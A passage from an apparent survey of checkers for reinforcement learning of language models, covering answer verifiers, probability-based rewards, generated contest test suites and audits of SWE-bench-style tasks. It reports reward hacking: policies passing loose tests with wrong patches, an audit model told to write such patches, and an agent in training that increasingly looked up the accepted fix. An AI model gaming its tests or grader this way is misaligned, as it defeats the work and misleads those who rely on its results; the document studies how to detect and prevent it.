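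xVerify-3B did better than the model that failed. It outputs its verdict directly, while the other model wrote out its reasoning first. Huang and colleagues suggest that this intermediate text gives a misleading answer more chances to affect the verdict. In a training run with xVerify-3B, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout. This is encouraging, but it is one run with one policy, and a stronger policy might learn to fool the verifier in ways that this one did not.

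### Rewarding the probability of the reference answer

Two methods avoid comparing answers. One is VeriFree, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*. The policy writes only its reasoning, and the training program then appends the reference answer from the key. The reward is the probability the policy assigns to that answer, given the reasoning.

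The idea follows from the ordinary exact-match reward. Let x be the question, z the reasoning and y* the reference answer, and let π(y | x, z) be the probability that the policy answers y after that reasoning. The average exact-match reward over all the answers it might give is

$$\sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x, z)\,\mathbf{1}[y = y^*] = \pi(y^* \mid x, z)$$

**1**[y = y*] is 1 if the answer is identical to the reference and 0 otherwise, so only the reference answer's term remains in the sum. VeriFree computes this average directly instead of estimating it from sampled answers, which makes the training signal less noisy. It also doesn't need a second model in memory.

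VeriFree, like exact matching, gives no credit for a correct answer written differently from the key. If, after sound reasoning, the policy would write 8/5 with probability 0.6 and 1.6 with probability 0.3, and the key has 8/5, the reward is 0.6, although the policy would be right 90% of the time. Zhou and colleagues limited the problem by training on reference answers of fewer than seven tokens, which leave little room for rewording. When they added equivalent answers to the keys of a mathematics set, results improved only slightly. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects, VeriFree raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 59.8% to 67.2%, compared with 65.9% for training with a model that compares answers. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the two methods were level.

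Longer answers cause another problem, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and one unlikely token can bring it close to zero. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the mean of the token probabilities instead. If three tokens have probabilities 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, raising the 0.01 to 0.05 multiplies the product by five but moves the mean only from 0.54 to 0.55.

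The mean can stay high even when the reasoning reaches the wrong conclusion. Suppose the reference is "The reaction is not spontaneous", each word is one token, and every word except "not" always has probability 0.9. After sound reasoning, "not" has probability 0.99 and the mean is 0.92. After reasoning to the opposite conclusion, "not" has probability 0.01, but the mean is still 0.72. RLPR therefore subtracts the score that the reference gets without any reasoning, and sets negative results to zero. If "not" has probability 0.5 without reasoning, that score is 0.82, so the sound reasoning gets a reward of about 0.1 and the faulty reasoning gets zero.

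Yu and colleagues used RLPR to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions from outside mathematics. The model averaged 53.6% over seven benchmarks, compared with 52.6% when trained with a rule-based checker and 49.4% with VeriFree, which they reran themselves. With a Llama model, the lead over rules was larger, 42.3% against 38.5%. Gupta and Joshi also cite a direct test of the reward on general questions. Given one right and one wrong response, RLPR scored the right one higher about 90% of the time, compared with 69% for a model that compares answers, 61% for rules and 50% for chance.

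Gupta and Joshi warn that these rewards still give too little credit to correct paraphrases, and that the same method gets different scores in papers that use different graders. Both methods still need an answer key, and both reward any reasoning, valid or not, that makes the reference answer more probable.

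## Generating test suites for standalone programs

A solution to a programming task has to work on every input the task allows, so it can't be checked against a single stored answer the way a number can. Training on code relies heavily on standalone programs, which read one input, print one output and depend on nothing else. Programming contest websites such as Codeforces and AtCoder offer tens of thousands of suitable problems, but most of these sites keep their official tests secret, so people training on the problems have to generate their own tests.

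Early test suites were small. HumanEval had only a few handwritten tests for each exercise. In 2023, the EvalPlus project expanded them about 80-fold, largely by altering and recombining existing inputs. The larger suite rejected wrong programs that the original tests had accepted, which lowered measured pass rates by up to 19 to 29%, depending on how many attempts each model was allowed.

### What a passed test suite shows

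Suppose a program has a fault that a fraction p of all permitted inputs trigger. The chance that n randomly chosen tests all miss it is

$$P(\text{missed}) = (1 - p)^n$$

If 1 input in 1,000 triggers a fault, 100 random tests will miss it with probability 0.999^100, or about 0.90. With 3,000 tests, the probability falls to about 0.05. If a fraction p of inputs triggers the fault, it takes about 3/p random tests to reduce the probability of missing it to 5%. More tests reduce it further, but never to zero.

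Trainers usually choose the tests in advance and reuse them on every attempt. If the 100 tests miss a fault, the policy receives full reward each time it makes that mistake.

Many faults occur only at the edge of the permitted range, where a well-chosen test can find them. Suppose a program must decide whether a whole number from 1 to 100 is the sum of two positive even numbers. If it answers "yes" to every even number, it is wrong only for 2. A test with the input 2 always catches this fault, while one hundred random tests miss it with probability 0.37.

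Contest problems also set a time limit, and even a huge number of random tests may not catch a program that is too slow. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes an AtCoder problem about a row of up to 100,000 squares of different heights. The task is to find the longest walk that starts on any square and keeps stepping right as long as the next square is no higher. A program written by a Qwen model simulated the walk from every square separately. On random heights most walks end after a step or two, so the program finished quickly. On a row that descends all the way, it would need about 5 billion steps, and it ran out of time. Random tests almost never contain a long descent, since the chance that even 20 random heights come out in descending order is about 4 in 10^19.

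Slow programs are common in training. Of the wrong programs that He et al. collected from three language models, 30% failed by exceeding the time limit, compared with 15% of the wrong programs written by people.

### From a problem statement to a test suite

HardTestGen, the system that He and colleagues built, follows a procedure that most recent systems share in outline.

1. A language model reads the problem and writes a generator, a program that produces inputs.
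2. The model also writes a validator, a program that discards inputs that break the problem's rules.
3. Reference solutions, usually programs that people submitted to the contest site, run on the remaining inputs and supply the expected outputs.
4. The system discards inputs on which the reference solutions disagree.
5. If a problem has several right answers, the model writes a special judge, a program that decides whether an output is acceptable instead of comparing it with the expected text.

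In earlier datasets, such as TACO, the model wrote the test inputs directly. A model cannot write out a network with a million points, so those tests were small and failed to catch slow programs. In HardTestGen, the model still writes ten small inputs directly, but generator programs produce the rest. Some generators produce random inputs. For problems with yes-or-no answers, separate generators produce inputs for each answer, because random inputs might nearly all have the same one. For "hacking" inputs, the model first describes some flawed solutions, then writes generators for inputs that would make them fail.

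The validator mainly prevents false negatives. Suppose the task is to order a set of jobs so that each comes after the jobs it depends on. If an input contains jobs that depend on each other in a circle, no correct output exists, and a correct program may crash. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied validators to the 1.18 million generated tests in CodeContests, a widely used dataset from 2022, and only 67.1% passed. On more than 4,000 problems, the old tests rejected at least 90% of the correct submissions, because of illegal inputs and the lack of special judges.

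Validators can be wrong too. Wang and colleagues run each one on the sample inputs from the problem statement, which it must accept. This exposes validators that are too strict, but not those that omit a rule. In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) instead have a model try to break the validator with illegal inputs that it should reject and unusual legal inputs that it should accept. People had to intervene on fewer than 5% of problems, mostly hard ones where a rule was itself difficult to check.

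HardTestGen uses up to eight reference solutions per problem and requires two of them to agree on more than 90% of the inputs. Agreement can't expose a mistake that both solutions share, but such mistakes are less likely because different people wrote the solutions. HardTestGen produced tests for 26,600 of 32,500 problems, with an average of 39 tests and a cost of $0.23 per problem. Every reference solution was wrong on 6.6% of the problems, and nothing passed the agreement filter on another 5.9%.

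About a quarter of the problems needed a special judge because more than one output can be correct. For example, one problem requires T divided by X to within 0.001. TACO's tests compared the output with a stored text, so they rejected a correct program that printed ten decimal places. Some problems also require the program to send queries before it gives its answer, and for these *AutoCode* (2025) adds an "interactor", a program that responds to the queries.

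Adding tests can only reduce false positives, because a program must pass them all, but each faulty test can create false negatives. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) measured both effects on a random sample of 300 problems. Generated tests reduced the average false positive rate from 8.3% to 2.1%. They also lowered the pass rate of known-correct solutions on 134 of the 257 problems that received new tests, though that rate stayed close to 100% on most problems.

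### Mutation, property-based, metamorphic and differential testing

Software engineers have several established ways to find weak tests, or to test a program when nobody has stored the right output.

Mutation testing measures how well tests detect faults. An engineer takes a trusted program, introduces a small fault to make a mutant, and sees whether any test fails. Suppose a program passes a student if `score >= 50`, and the mutant has `score > 50`. Tests with scores of 30 and 80 give the same results for both programs, but a test with a score of 50 gives different results and so "kills" the mutant. The method needs a reference solution, because the original program determines the right output. Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test can kill them. *VeriContest* (2026) uses flawed programs in a similar way to test formal specifications.

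Property-based testing generates many inputs and checks that every output has a stated property. For a program that compresses text, the property might be that decompressing the result gives back the original. This needs no reference solution, but someone has to choose the property, and it may be too weak to rule out bad programs, such as a compressor that returns its input unchanged.

Metamorphic testing compares a program's outputs on related inputs. For example, if all roads are two-way, the shortest route from A to B must be as long as the shortest route from B to A. If a program gives two different lengths, we know it is wrong without needing a reference solution. But a program that always answers 0 would still pass. Blum and Kannan's checkers also run a program on related inputs, but they choose the inputs so that any wrong answer has a known, high chance of being caught.

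Differential testing runs two programs on the same inputs and checks whether their outputs differ. Given the list (1, 2, 3, 10), one program might report a median of 2 and another 2.5, so at least one is wrong. The tester doesn't have to trust either program in advance, but needs a reference solution or a person to determine which is wrong. HardTestGen's agreement filter applies a form of differential testing to the reference solutions.

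### How accurate generated tests are

To measure a test suite's accuracy, researchers need programs that have been independently judged correct or incorrect. He et al. collected ten programs from each of three language models for each of 1,253 problems, and ten human submissions for each of 800 Codeforces problems. They obtained the true verdicts from AtCoder's official tests, a partial archive of which is public, and from Codeforces itself. Of the models' programs for Codeforces problems, they submitted half of those on which the competing test suites disagreed but only 5% of those on which the suites agreed, so disputed programs have more weight in the results than they would in training.

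The table shows each suite's precision and then its recall, the measures Huang and colleagues used for answer checkers. Each figure is an average over four difficulty levels.

| Who wrote the programs | TACO | CodeContests | HardTestGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61% / 79% | 52% / 86% | 79% / 92% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 70% / 79% | 62% / 90% | 82% / 95% |
| GPT-4o | 88% / 75% | 85% / 89% | 93% / 96% |
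| People | 81% / 81% | 78% / 86% | 79% / 93% |

HardTestGen has the highest recall throughout, and the highest precision on programs written by models. Much of the gain comes from the hacking inputs. Without them, its precision on the 7-billion-parameter model's programs drops from 79% to 65%, while recall hardly changes.

HardTestGen's tests are still poor on the hardest problems, where they matter most, though the averages obscure this. Only 56% of the 7-billion-parameter model's programs that passed the tests on these problems were right. That is a large improvement on TACO's 18%, but a policy like this model would still earn 44% of its rewards on these problems for wrong programs. For GPT-4o, whose programs were right more often to begin with, 82% of those that passed the same tests were right.

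On human submissions, TACO's tests have slightly higher precision than HardTestGen's. According to He et al., HardTestGen does better on models' programs because models submit slow programs more often than people do, and large inputs catch these.

Wang and colleagues used far more data, running 1.72 million contest submissions through the original CodeContests tests and their own, CodeContests+. The submissions included up to 100 correct and 100 incorrect ones for each of 10,166 problems. With about 98 tests per problem, CodeContests+ had almost twice as many problems as the original with low rates of both rejecting correct submissions and accepting incorrect ones. Even with 25 tests per problem, a quarter as many as the original, it had over 80% more such problems. They also published the error rates for each problem so that trainers can drop problems with bad tests.

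CodeHacker starts from wrong submissions that existing tests accept. A language model analyses the code of one such submission, checks for possible bugs using small inputs, and then writes a test meant to make it fail. For example, some submissions compare long strings by reducing each to a short number, called a hash. CodeHacker can calculate two different strings with the same hash. Random inputs would almost never contain such a pair. Only about 0.4% of submissions used hashes that CodeHacker could attack this way, but it made all of them fail.

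Shi and colleagues compared five test suites on 2,000 problems, half of which needed a special judge:

| Test suite | Wrong programs accepted, ordinary problems | Right programs rejected, ordinary problems | Wrong programs accepted, special judge | Right programs rejected, special judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 24% | 1% | 22% | 15% |
| HardTestGen | 21% | 2% | 25% | 13% |
| TACO | 16% | 4% | 15% | 17% |
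| CodeContests+ | 14% | 4% | 16% | 3% |
| CodeHacker | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% |

They first removed illegal inputs from every suite and used their own improved judges, so the older suites reject fewer correct programs here than they would as published. HardTestGen accepts more incorrect programs than TACO, which fits He and colleagues' own result for human submissions. A ranking based on human mistakes may therefore not hold for a policy's mistakes.

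The same caution applies to CodeHacker's 4%. Its tests target particular wrong submissions that CodeContests+ had accepted, so they naturally do well on those submissions. They may do less well on the new mistakes that a policy makes during training.

### Tests built from near-misses

*Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces RobustTests, which resembles mutation testing but uses a language model, Kimi K2, to write the faulty programs. The model writes programs with subtle mistakes, and the system keeps those that pass some but not all of the existing tests. The system then shows these programs to the model and prompts it for inputs on which the reference solution succeeds and at least one faulty program fails. A validator removes illegal inputs, and the reference solution recomputes every expected output.

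Many of the resulting tests catch the same mistakes, so the system records which faulty programs each test catches, groups tests with similar records, and picks some from every group.

One of Zhang and colleagues' example problems gives a tree (a network of points with exactly one route between any two) and the sum of the distances from each point to all the others. The task is to find the length of every link, which must be at least 1. The problem came with 177 tests from CodeContests+, and 12 distinct faulty programs from Kimi K2 led to 75 more. The system removed four tests from the combined set, then chose 40 of the remaining 248.

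At least one of the 40 tests was illegal, because its expected output included links of length 0. The validator had checked that the network was a tree and that the numbers were in range, but it would have had to solve the problem to check that suitable lengths existed. This test rejected correct programs written by the policy.

The validator rejected about 30% of the generated tests, and a manual check found that about 10% of those it accepted were still illegal. At that rate, a suite of 40 tests would contain about four illegal ones on average, and failing one is enough for a correct program to lose its reward.

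Zhang and colleagues respond by giving partial credit. A program that passes every test receives a reward of 1.1, one that passes none receives −0.1, and any other receives 0.1 times the fraction of tests it passes. A correct program that fails only the four illegal tests in a suite of 40 therefore receives 0.09 instead of nothing.

Partial credit has a drawback in GRPO, because dividing by the group's spread can magnify small differences in reward. Suppose one of eight attempts passes 36 of 40 tests and the other seven pass 20 each, for rewards of 0.09 and 0.05 respectively. The better attempt has an advantage of about 2.65, the same as if it alone had passed under a pass-or-fail reward. This helps if the four tests it failed are illegal, but if they are sound, training reinforces a wrong program as strongly as it would have reinforced a single correct one.

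Zhang and colleagues measure how much their tests differ in which faulty programs they catch, and how well a model trained on the tests performs. Unlike the other three projects' reports, theirs doesn't say how often the tests accept wrong submissions or reject right ones. The measure of variety relies on mistakes generated by Kimi K2, so it can't reveal kinds of mistakes that Kimi K2 didn't generate.

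### Effects on training

Better tests improved training in most of these projects' comparisons, but usually only slightly. In one comparison, He and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on about 5,000 problems, once with TACO's tests and once with HardTestGen's. They evaluated it on 105 problems from LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated benchmark. The model solved 38.5% of them in one attempt before training, 37.0% after training with TACO's tests, and 39.4% after training with HardTestGen's.

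A difference of one percentage point is about one problem out of 105, so neither change means much alone. The results are clearer for ten attempts, where the share of problems solved at least once rose from 56.2% to 57.1% with TACO's tests and to 64.8% with HardTestGen's.

Wang and colleagues compared the old and new CodeContests tests by using each to train a 32-billion-parameter model. The new tests raised the model's LiveCodeBench score from 95.8% to 96.5% on easy problems, from 78.6% to 81.2% on medium ones and from 32.9% to 34.0% on hard ones.

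Zhang and colleagues trained another 32-billion-parameter model on about 3,300 problems of moderate difficulty. Every suite had about 40 tests per problem. The model's LiveCodeBench score after training was:

| Tests used in training | Pass-or-fail reward | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests+ | 65.4% | 66.3% |
| RobustTests without the validator | 66.0% | 67.2% |
| RobustTests | 67.8% | 68.4% |

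Zhang and colleagues report a gain of 3 points over CodeContests+ from combining new tests with a new reward that gives partial credit. With a pass-or-fail reward, the new tests alone add 2.4 points, and partial credit adds about half a point more. Partial credit helps most without the validator, when more of the tests are wrong. *PaCoRe* (2026), which describes another large training run, also reports that a reward based on the share of tests passed did much better than a pass-or-fail one.

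HardTestGen scored 65.3% in the same comparison, slightly less than the 65.8% for tests that a model wrote directly, so its advantage in accuracy did not carry over to this training run. This may be because Zhang and colleagues reimplemented it and capped its tests at 40. The half-point difference may also be noise.

### When a model writes both the tests and the solutions

All these systems rely on reference solutions that people wrote. A newly invented problem may have none, so a model must also supply the expected outputs. If the model misreads the problem, its tests and its solutions can share the mistake. For example, a model that overlooks the word "positive" in the even-number problem could write a test that expects "yes" for the input 2. That test would accept the model's own wrong program and reject a correct one.

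AceCoder, an earlier system, asks a model for complete tests, has a stronger model solve the problem, and discards every test that the solution fails. This removes many tests with wrong outputs, but it also removes any sound test that exposes a fault in the solution. He et al. ran AceCoder's method on 165 AtCoder problems, with 50 programs for each. Its tests accepted 32.5% of the wrong programs and rejected 2.6% of the right ones.

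One remedy is a brute-force reference program, which tries every possibility. A model can often write one correctly even when it can't find a fast solution. In an example from He and colleagues, two rows of cards contain jokers that can each stand for any of seven letters, and the task is to decide whether the rows can be made to match. The model failed to solve the problem directly, but it wrote a correct program that tried every replacement. Ten jokers already give 282 million combinations, so such a program can supply answers only for small inputs.

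He and colleagues therefore used ten small inputs, with expected outputs computed by brute force, plus one maximum-size input that a program passed if it finished in time. This reduced the false positive rate from 32.5% to 17.7%, and the false negative rate was 2.2%. Part of the improvement must come from the large input, because AceCoder's tests were too small to catch slow programs. Nothing checks the output on the large input, so a program that gives wrong answers only for very large numbers can still pass. The expected outputs for the small inputs can also be wrong if the brute-force program is based on a misreading of the problem.

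Choosing tests that kill mutants helps counter a model's tendency to write tests that are too easy. It doesn't make the expected outputs more reliable, so RobustTests still requires a reference solution. CodeHacker uses real submissions, so the faults it targets are not limited to those a model can generate.

*Learning to Solve and Verify* (Lin et al., 2025) proposes training the tester alongside the policy. The tester earns reward for tests that correct programs pass and incorrect ones fail, so it can learn to target the policy's current mistakes. Writing such tests is hard. In CodeHacker's experiments, DeepSeek V3.2 exposed errors in 65% of the incorrect submissions it tested when it could reason first, and 24% when it could not.

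Joint training still needs an independent way to tell which programs are right. If the only evidence is that the tests and the solutions agree, a tester and a policy that both ignore the word "positive" will both be rewarded for the answer "yes" on input 2.

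## Testing changes to real software projects

Much programming work involves changing existing software, where a fix in one file can break a feature in another. Trainers can take tests for such tasks from open-source projects, which keep a public record of past changes and the tests that came with them, instead of generating tests from scratch. But trainers use these tests to judge whatever change a policy makes, even though developers wrote them to confirm one particular change.

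### From project history to a task

A project keeps its code in a repository, which stores every past version. Users report bugs and request features in short texts called issues. To resolve an issue, a developer submits a patch (a set of edits to the code), usually with new tests, and the maintainers review and accept it. A program can turn this record into a task as follows.

1. It restores the repository to its state just before the accepted patch. The policy will work on this snapshot.
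2. It runs the tests, including the new ones, on the snapshot, and again after applying the accepted patch.
3. It labels tests that fail the first time and pass the second as "fail-to-pass". These check whether a patch resolves the issue.
4. It labels tests that pass both times as "pass-to-pass". These check whether a patch breaks something that used to work.

The policy receives the issue and the snapshot but not the tests. It can read files, run commands and edit code, and it gets the reward only if its patch passes every test of both kinds.

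The 2023 benchmark SWE-bench applied this method to 12 Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that software engineers later reviewed 1,699 of its problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Its intended successor, SWE-bench Pro, has 731 public tasks and, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, adds tasks in Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. R2E-Gym and SWE-Gym are collections of tasks for training.

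Collections usually include a task if its tests fail on the snapshot and pass with the accepted patch. This shows that the accepted patch can earn the reward, but not whether the tests would pass other correct patches or fail incorrect ones.

### Tests that reject right fixes

One SWE-bench Verified task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The accepted patch added a function named `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name. The name doesn't appear in the issue, so a patch can solve the problem and still fail because it has no function with that name. OpenAI calls such tests too narrow. Other tests are too wide. An accepted patch to SymPy fixed three separate issues, and its tests cover all three, but the task description includes only one.

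OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each. At least 59.4% had serious flaws in the tests or the description. Tests were too narrow in 35.5% of the problems and too wide in 18.8%. These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark, because problems that models often fail are more likely to have faulty tests. The flawed problems OpenAI found make up about 16% of the full 500, and the true share could be higher because it did not audit the rest.

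A policy can still pass a test like this if it has memorised details of the project. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter named `edit_only` that the task description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning described the parameter as part of a later version of the software.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing it too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%), so OpenAI estimates that about 30% are. The best models already passed 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% are broken, those models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken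 tasks have tests that accept incomplete fixes, and on others a model may have guessed or remembered an unstated requirement.

Training collections have had less scrutiny than benchmarks. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents*, had two language models look for details that SWE-Gym's tests check but the issue leaves open, such as the exact wording of a message. For each suspect detail, the models wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue but differed on that detail, and ran the tests on it. In 55% of the 2,001 tasks, the tests rejected an alternative that the model that wrote it considered reasonable. The share is 48% counting only verdicts that both models upheld. Two of the researchers, who did not know the verdicts, both judged the detail to be open in only 33 of 45 suspect cases, so the true share may be lower still.

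One task from the pandas data library is to add a warning about an outdated kind of input. The issue doesn't give the wording, but the hidden test requires the original developers' exact sentence. In one group of eight attempts, all added a warning but only two passed, and both had reproduced that sentence, so training rewards matching the wording.

### Tests that accept wrong fixes

A developer who writes a test already has the fix and has little reason to imagine wrong ones. Snowflake, a data company, gives an example from a project where an issue asks the developers to rename `EnumMeta` to `EnumType`, as Python did. The tests check only that the new name exists, so a one-line patch that makes `EnumType` a second name for `EnumMeta` passes all 20 tests without renaming anything.

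Snowflake's *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such gaps in tasks from R2E-Gym and two other collections. Of 21,099 tasks, 17,861 passed the usual admission check. A language model with access to the accepted patch and the tests then wrote plausible wrong patches and ran the tests on them. On 5,351 of these tasks (30%), a wrong patch earned full reward. On another 926, the model judged that even the accepted patch did not fix the issue.

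*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) adds a stricter check to this kind of attack, in which a language model tries to write patches that pass the tests without solving the issue. A patch counts as a successful attack only if it passes the tests and behaves differently from the accepted patch on at least one input. The first version of the audit lacked this comparison and reported wrong patches on 14 of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks (28.6%), and Gupta and Joshi quote nearly the same figure. On three of those 14 tasks, the model had only reproduced the right fix, so Rajan lowered the rate to 22.4%.

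| Tasks | Attacker | Tasks that accept a patch counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 49 tasks | Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified, same tasks | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% |
| R2E-Gym, 16 tasks | Claude Sonnet 4 | 2 to 4 tasks (12.5% to 25%) |

The rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. It also depends on what counts as wrong, because a patch can differ from the accepted one and still be a reasonable fix. If a patch counts as wrong only when it behaves differently from the accepted one on an input that the issue describes, the SWE-bench Verified rates fall to 8.2% and 21.8%. The sample is also small and comes from only two of the 12 projects.

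Tests that can accept a wrong patch may rarely do so. To estimate how many ordinary passing patches are wrong, Rajan examined 873 that had passed their tests and been used to train an open coding model. A language model reviewed the differences and judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes. In a similar set from R2E-Gym, the figure was 5.4%, and one of the wrong fixes still set a web cookie for every subdomain when the user had asked it not to.

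Zhang, Xu and colleagues found a much higher share. Of 1,854 passing patches by a 9-billion-parameter model, 26.1% broke behaviour that the accepted patch leaves unchanged. Rajan's reviewer looked at cases described in the issue, so the two audits catch largely different faults, and neither gives the total share of faulty patches.

Repairing tasks by hand reduces these problems but doesn't eliminate them. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing flagged tasks and checking repairs, which left 642 tasks. Claude Opus 5 now passes 99.4% of them, so very few can still be impossible. However, a patch can pass and still be wrong. Rajan sampled 100 of the repaired tasks and found that wrong patches had passed on 23 of them.

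### Repairing the tests or the issue

To tighten loose test suites, Rajan had a language model write more tests for tasks with known wrong patches. Of 105 new tests that ran to a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the accepted patch. Some imported code from the wrong place, and others asserted the opposite of the documented behaviour. In a run without a filter, an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's output) concluded that the new tests had repaired seven of eight tasks, but running the tests confirmed one repair.

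A program can easily catch these errors by running each new test on both the accepted patch and the wrong patch, and keeping the test only if the accepted patch passes and the wrong one fails. With this rule, Rajan later produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in one set of training data. A test that satisfies the rule can still reject a different correct fix. Zhang, Xu and colleagues therefore also required that every sampled patch they had not classed as wrong pass their new tests.

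When a test requires something the issue omits, rewriting the issue can be better than changing the test. On one task, a model's passes in eight attempts rose from zero to seven after Zhang, Xu and colleagues added a sentence stating the missing requirement. They attempted 588 repairs of this kind, of which only 184 succeeded, and removed most of the other faulty tasks.

Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, trained a model to write better tests. For each issue, the model writes both a patch and a test. The training program makes mutants of the patch and collects those that the benchmark's tests reject, along with other failed attempts at the issue. The model's test earns credit for the share of these wrong patches that it rejects. It loses credit when its result differs from the benchmark's, and loses twice as much for accepting a wrong patch as for rejecting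 a right one.

The comparison of test writers used a fixed set of repairs for 270 SWE-bench Verified issues kept out of training. After this training, the model's tests rejected 87.4% of wrong repairs, versus 73.0% for a version trained only to imitate recorded attempts. They also accepted more of the correct repairs. When the model made eight attempts at an issue and used its tests to choose one, the chosen repair was correct on 50.5% of issues, up from 38.5%.

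Even so, only 41.7% of the repairs that passed the trained model's tests were right, probably because the set contained far more wrong repairs than right ones. Here, too, a repair counts as right if it passes the benchmark's tests. A model trained to match those tests' results perfectly would therefore copy their mistakes, such as requiring a function called `get_annotation`.

### What better tasks bring to training

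Snowflake reports two comparisons in which only the training tasks differed, both using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. In the first, it trained one copy of the model on 7,500 tasks that had passed its audit, some with rewritten issues, and another on 7,500 that had failed. The tasks that passed gave better results on held-out problems at all five measurements, by 1.3 to 7.5 points. In the second, it trained the model on 4,889 tasks with loose tests, once with the original tests and once with stronger ones. The stronger tests gave better results at every measurement, although the model reliably solved fewer of the training tasks (29.0% compared with 40.9%).

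Snowflake concludes that the missing 12 points were never real successes. Some of the stronger tests may instead reject correct fixes, but if that were the main cause, the model would be unlikely to do better on other problems. Snowflake was testing its own system, and the results come from single runs.

The audited tasks account for only part of the system's progress. With unaltered R2E-Gym tasks, improvements to the training method alone raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 47.4% to 62.0%. Using the larger, audited collection raised it to 65.0%. On the original SWE-bench Pro, Liu and colleagues report 38.3% both with and without the audited tasks.

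Zhang, Xu and colleagues ran a smaller but more carefully controlled test. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on sets of 512 tasks, three times per set. All the sets except the filtered one matched in difficulty.

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified (397 tasks) | SWE-bench Pro V2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original SWE-Gym tasks | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original, without tasks the model never solved | 61.3% | 51.4% |
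| Audited for tests that reject right fixes | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited, plus new tests against wrong fixes | 62.6% | 57.3% |

Trainers often drop tasks that a model never solves, assuming they are too hard. In the original set, 74% of these tasks had a test that rejects correct fixes, compared with 20% of the tasks that the model sometimes solved. Dropping the never-solved tasks helped little because GRPO provides almost no training signal when every attempt in a group fails. The faulty tasks that the model sometimes solved remained in the set and supplied about a fifth of the groups from which it could learn.

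Adding tests to catch wrong fixes made no detectable difference, which seems to conflict with Snowflake's result. The new tests covered only 143 of the 512 tasks and rejected about a quarter of the wrong patches that the old tests accepted, whereas Snowflake strengthened the tests on every task in its comparison. The benchmarks' own tests also accept some wrong patches, so a policy that learned to write fewer wrong patches might not score higher.

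### Isolating the grader

An agent that can reach its grader may alter it or probe it for information about the tests, so designers need to run the grader where the agent has no access. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) runs the tests in a separate container (a sealed-off software environment) on a copy of the agent's work. Designers also need to keep the agent away from any record of the accepted patch. Snowflake describes a training run without this protection in which the share of attempts where the agent searched such records rose from about 5% to 99% within 200 steps.

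Isolation protects the tests from interference but doesn't make them any stricter. The one-line `EnumType` patch would pass in a perfectly isolated grader.

### Whether checkers must keep improving

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team that develops the Qwen models, argues that no fixed checker can stay effective as policies improve. People never write down everything they want from software, so tests capture only part of it. Training then pushes the policy towards anything that passes the tests, including results nobody wanted, and a stronger policy can find more of these unwanted results. The team concludes that developers must keep rebuilding their checkers alongside the models.

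The team reports that removing leaked information from its training tasks was not enough, because agents found other shortcuts. It then filtered out poorly specified tasks and monitored how agents reached their results. Across three benchmarks, the share of problems solved by shortcuts fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share solved legitimately rose from 40.2% to 60.5%.

The audits strongly support the claim that tests check only part of what people want. Rajan's results also fit the claim about stronger models, since a newer model got far more wrong patches past the same tests. But Rajan instructed the attacker to write wrong patches and showed it part of the accepted fix. Without that excerpt, the newer model's success rate fell from 57.8% to 32.0%. A policy in training gets no such instruction and might never look for these gaps.

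Two training experiments found no sign that the share of faulty programs among those passing weak tests grows during training. Zhang, Xu and colleagues applied their new tests to patches from runs that had used only the old ones. On the affected tasks, the new tests rejected about 19% of the patches that had passed the old ones, and this share did not rise as the policy improved. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) trained models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on short Python exercises, with either the original tests or a much larger set. The share of rewarded programs that the larger set would reject did not grow over 400 steps. In the main experiment, the weaker tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but models trained with the two sets differed by only 0.2 points on new exercises.

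These runs were short and used small models, so they can't rule out growth in longer runs or with stronger models. In Snowflake's run, by contrast, the shortcut of looking up the accepted patch spread to nearly every attempt, probably because it works on many tasks and so training keeps reinforcing it. A mistake that gets through a gap in one project's tests may be useless on other projects.

The results so far support repairing tests before training more strongly than updating them during training. Snowflake's gains, like those of Zhang, Xu and colleagues, came from correcting faults that were there from the start. Researchers could check the Qwen team's claim directly by training one policy against fixed tests and another, at the same total cost, against tests that people or models keep updating. Mohsin and colleagues come closest to this because they make mutants from the policy's latest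 patches, but they use the same benchmark tests throughout to decide which patches are right.

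## Proof assistants as checkers

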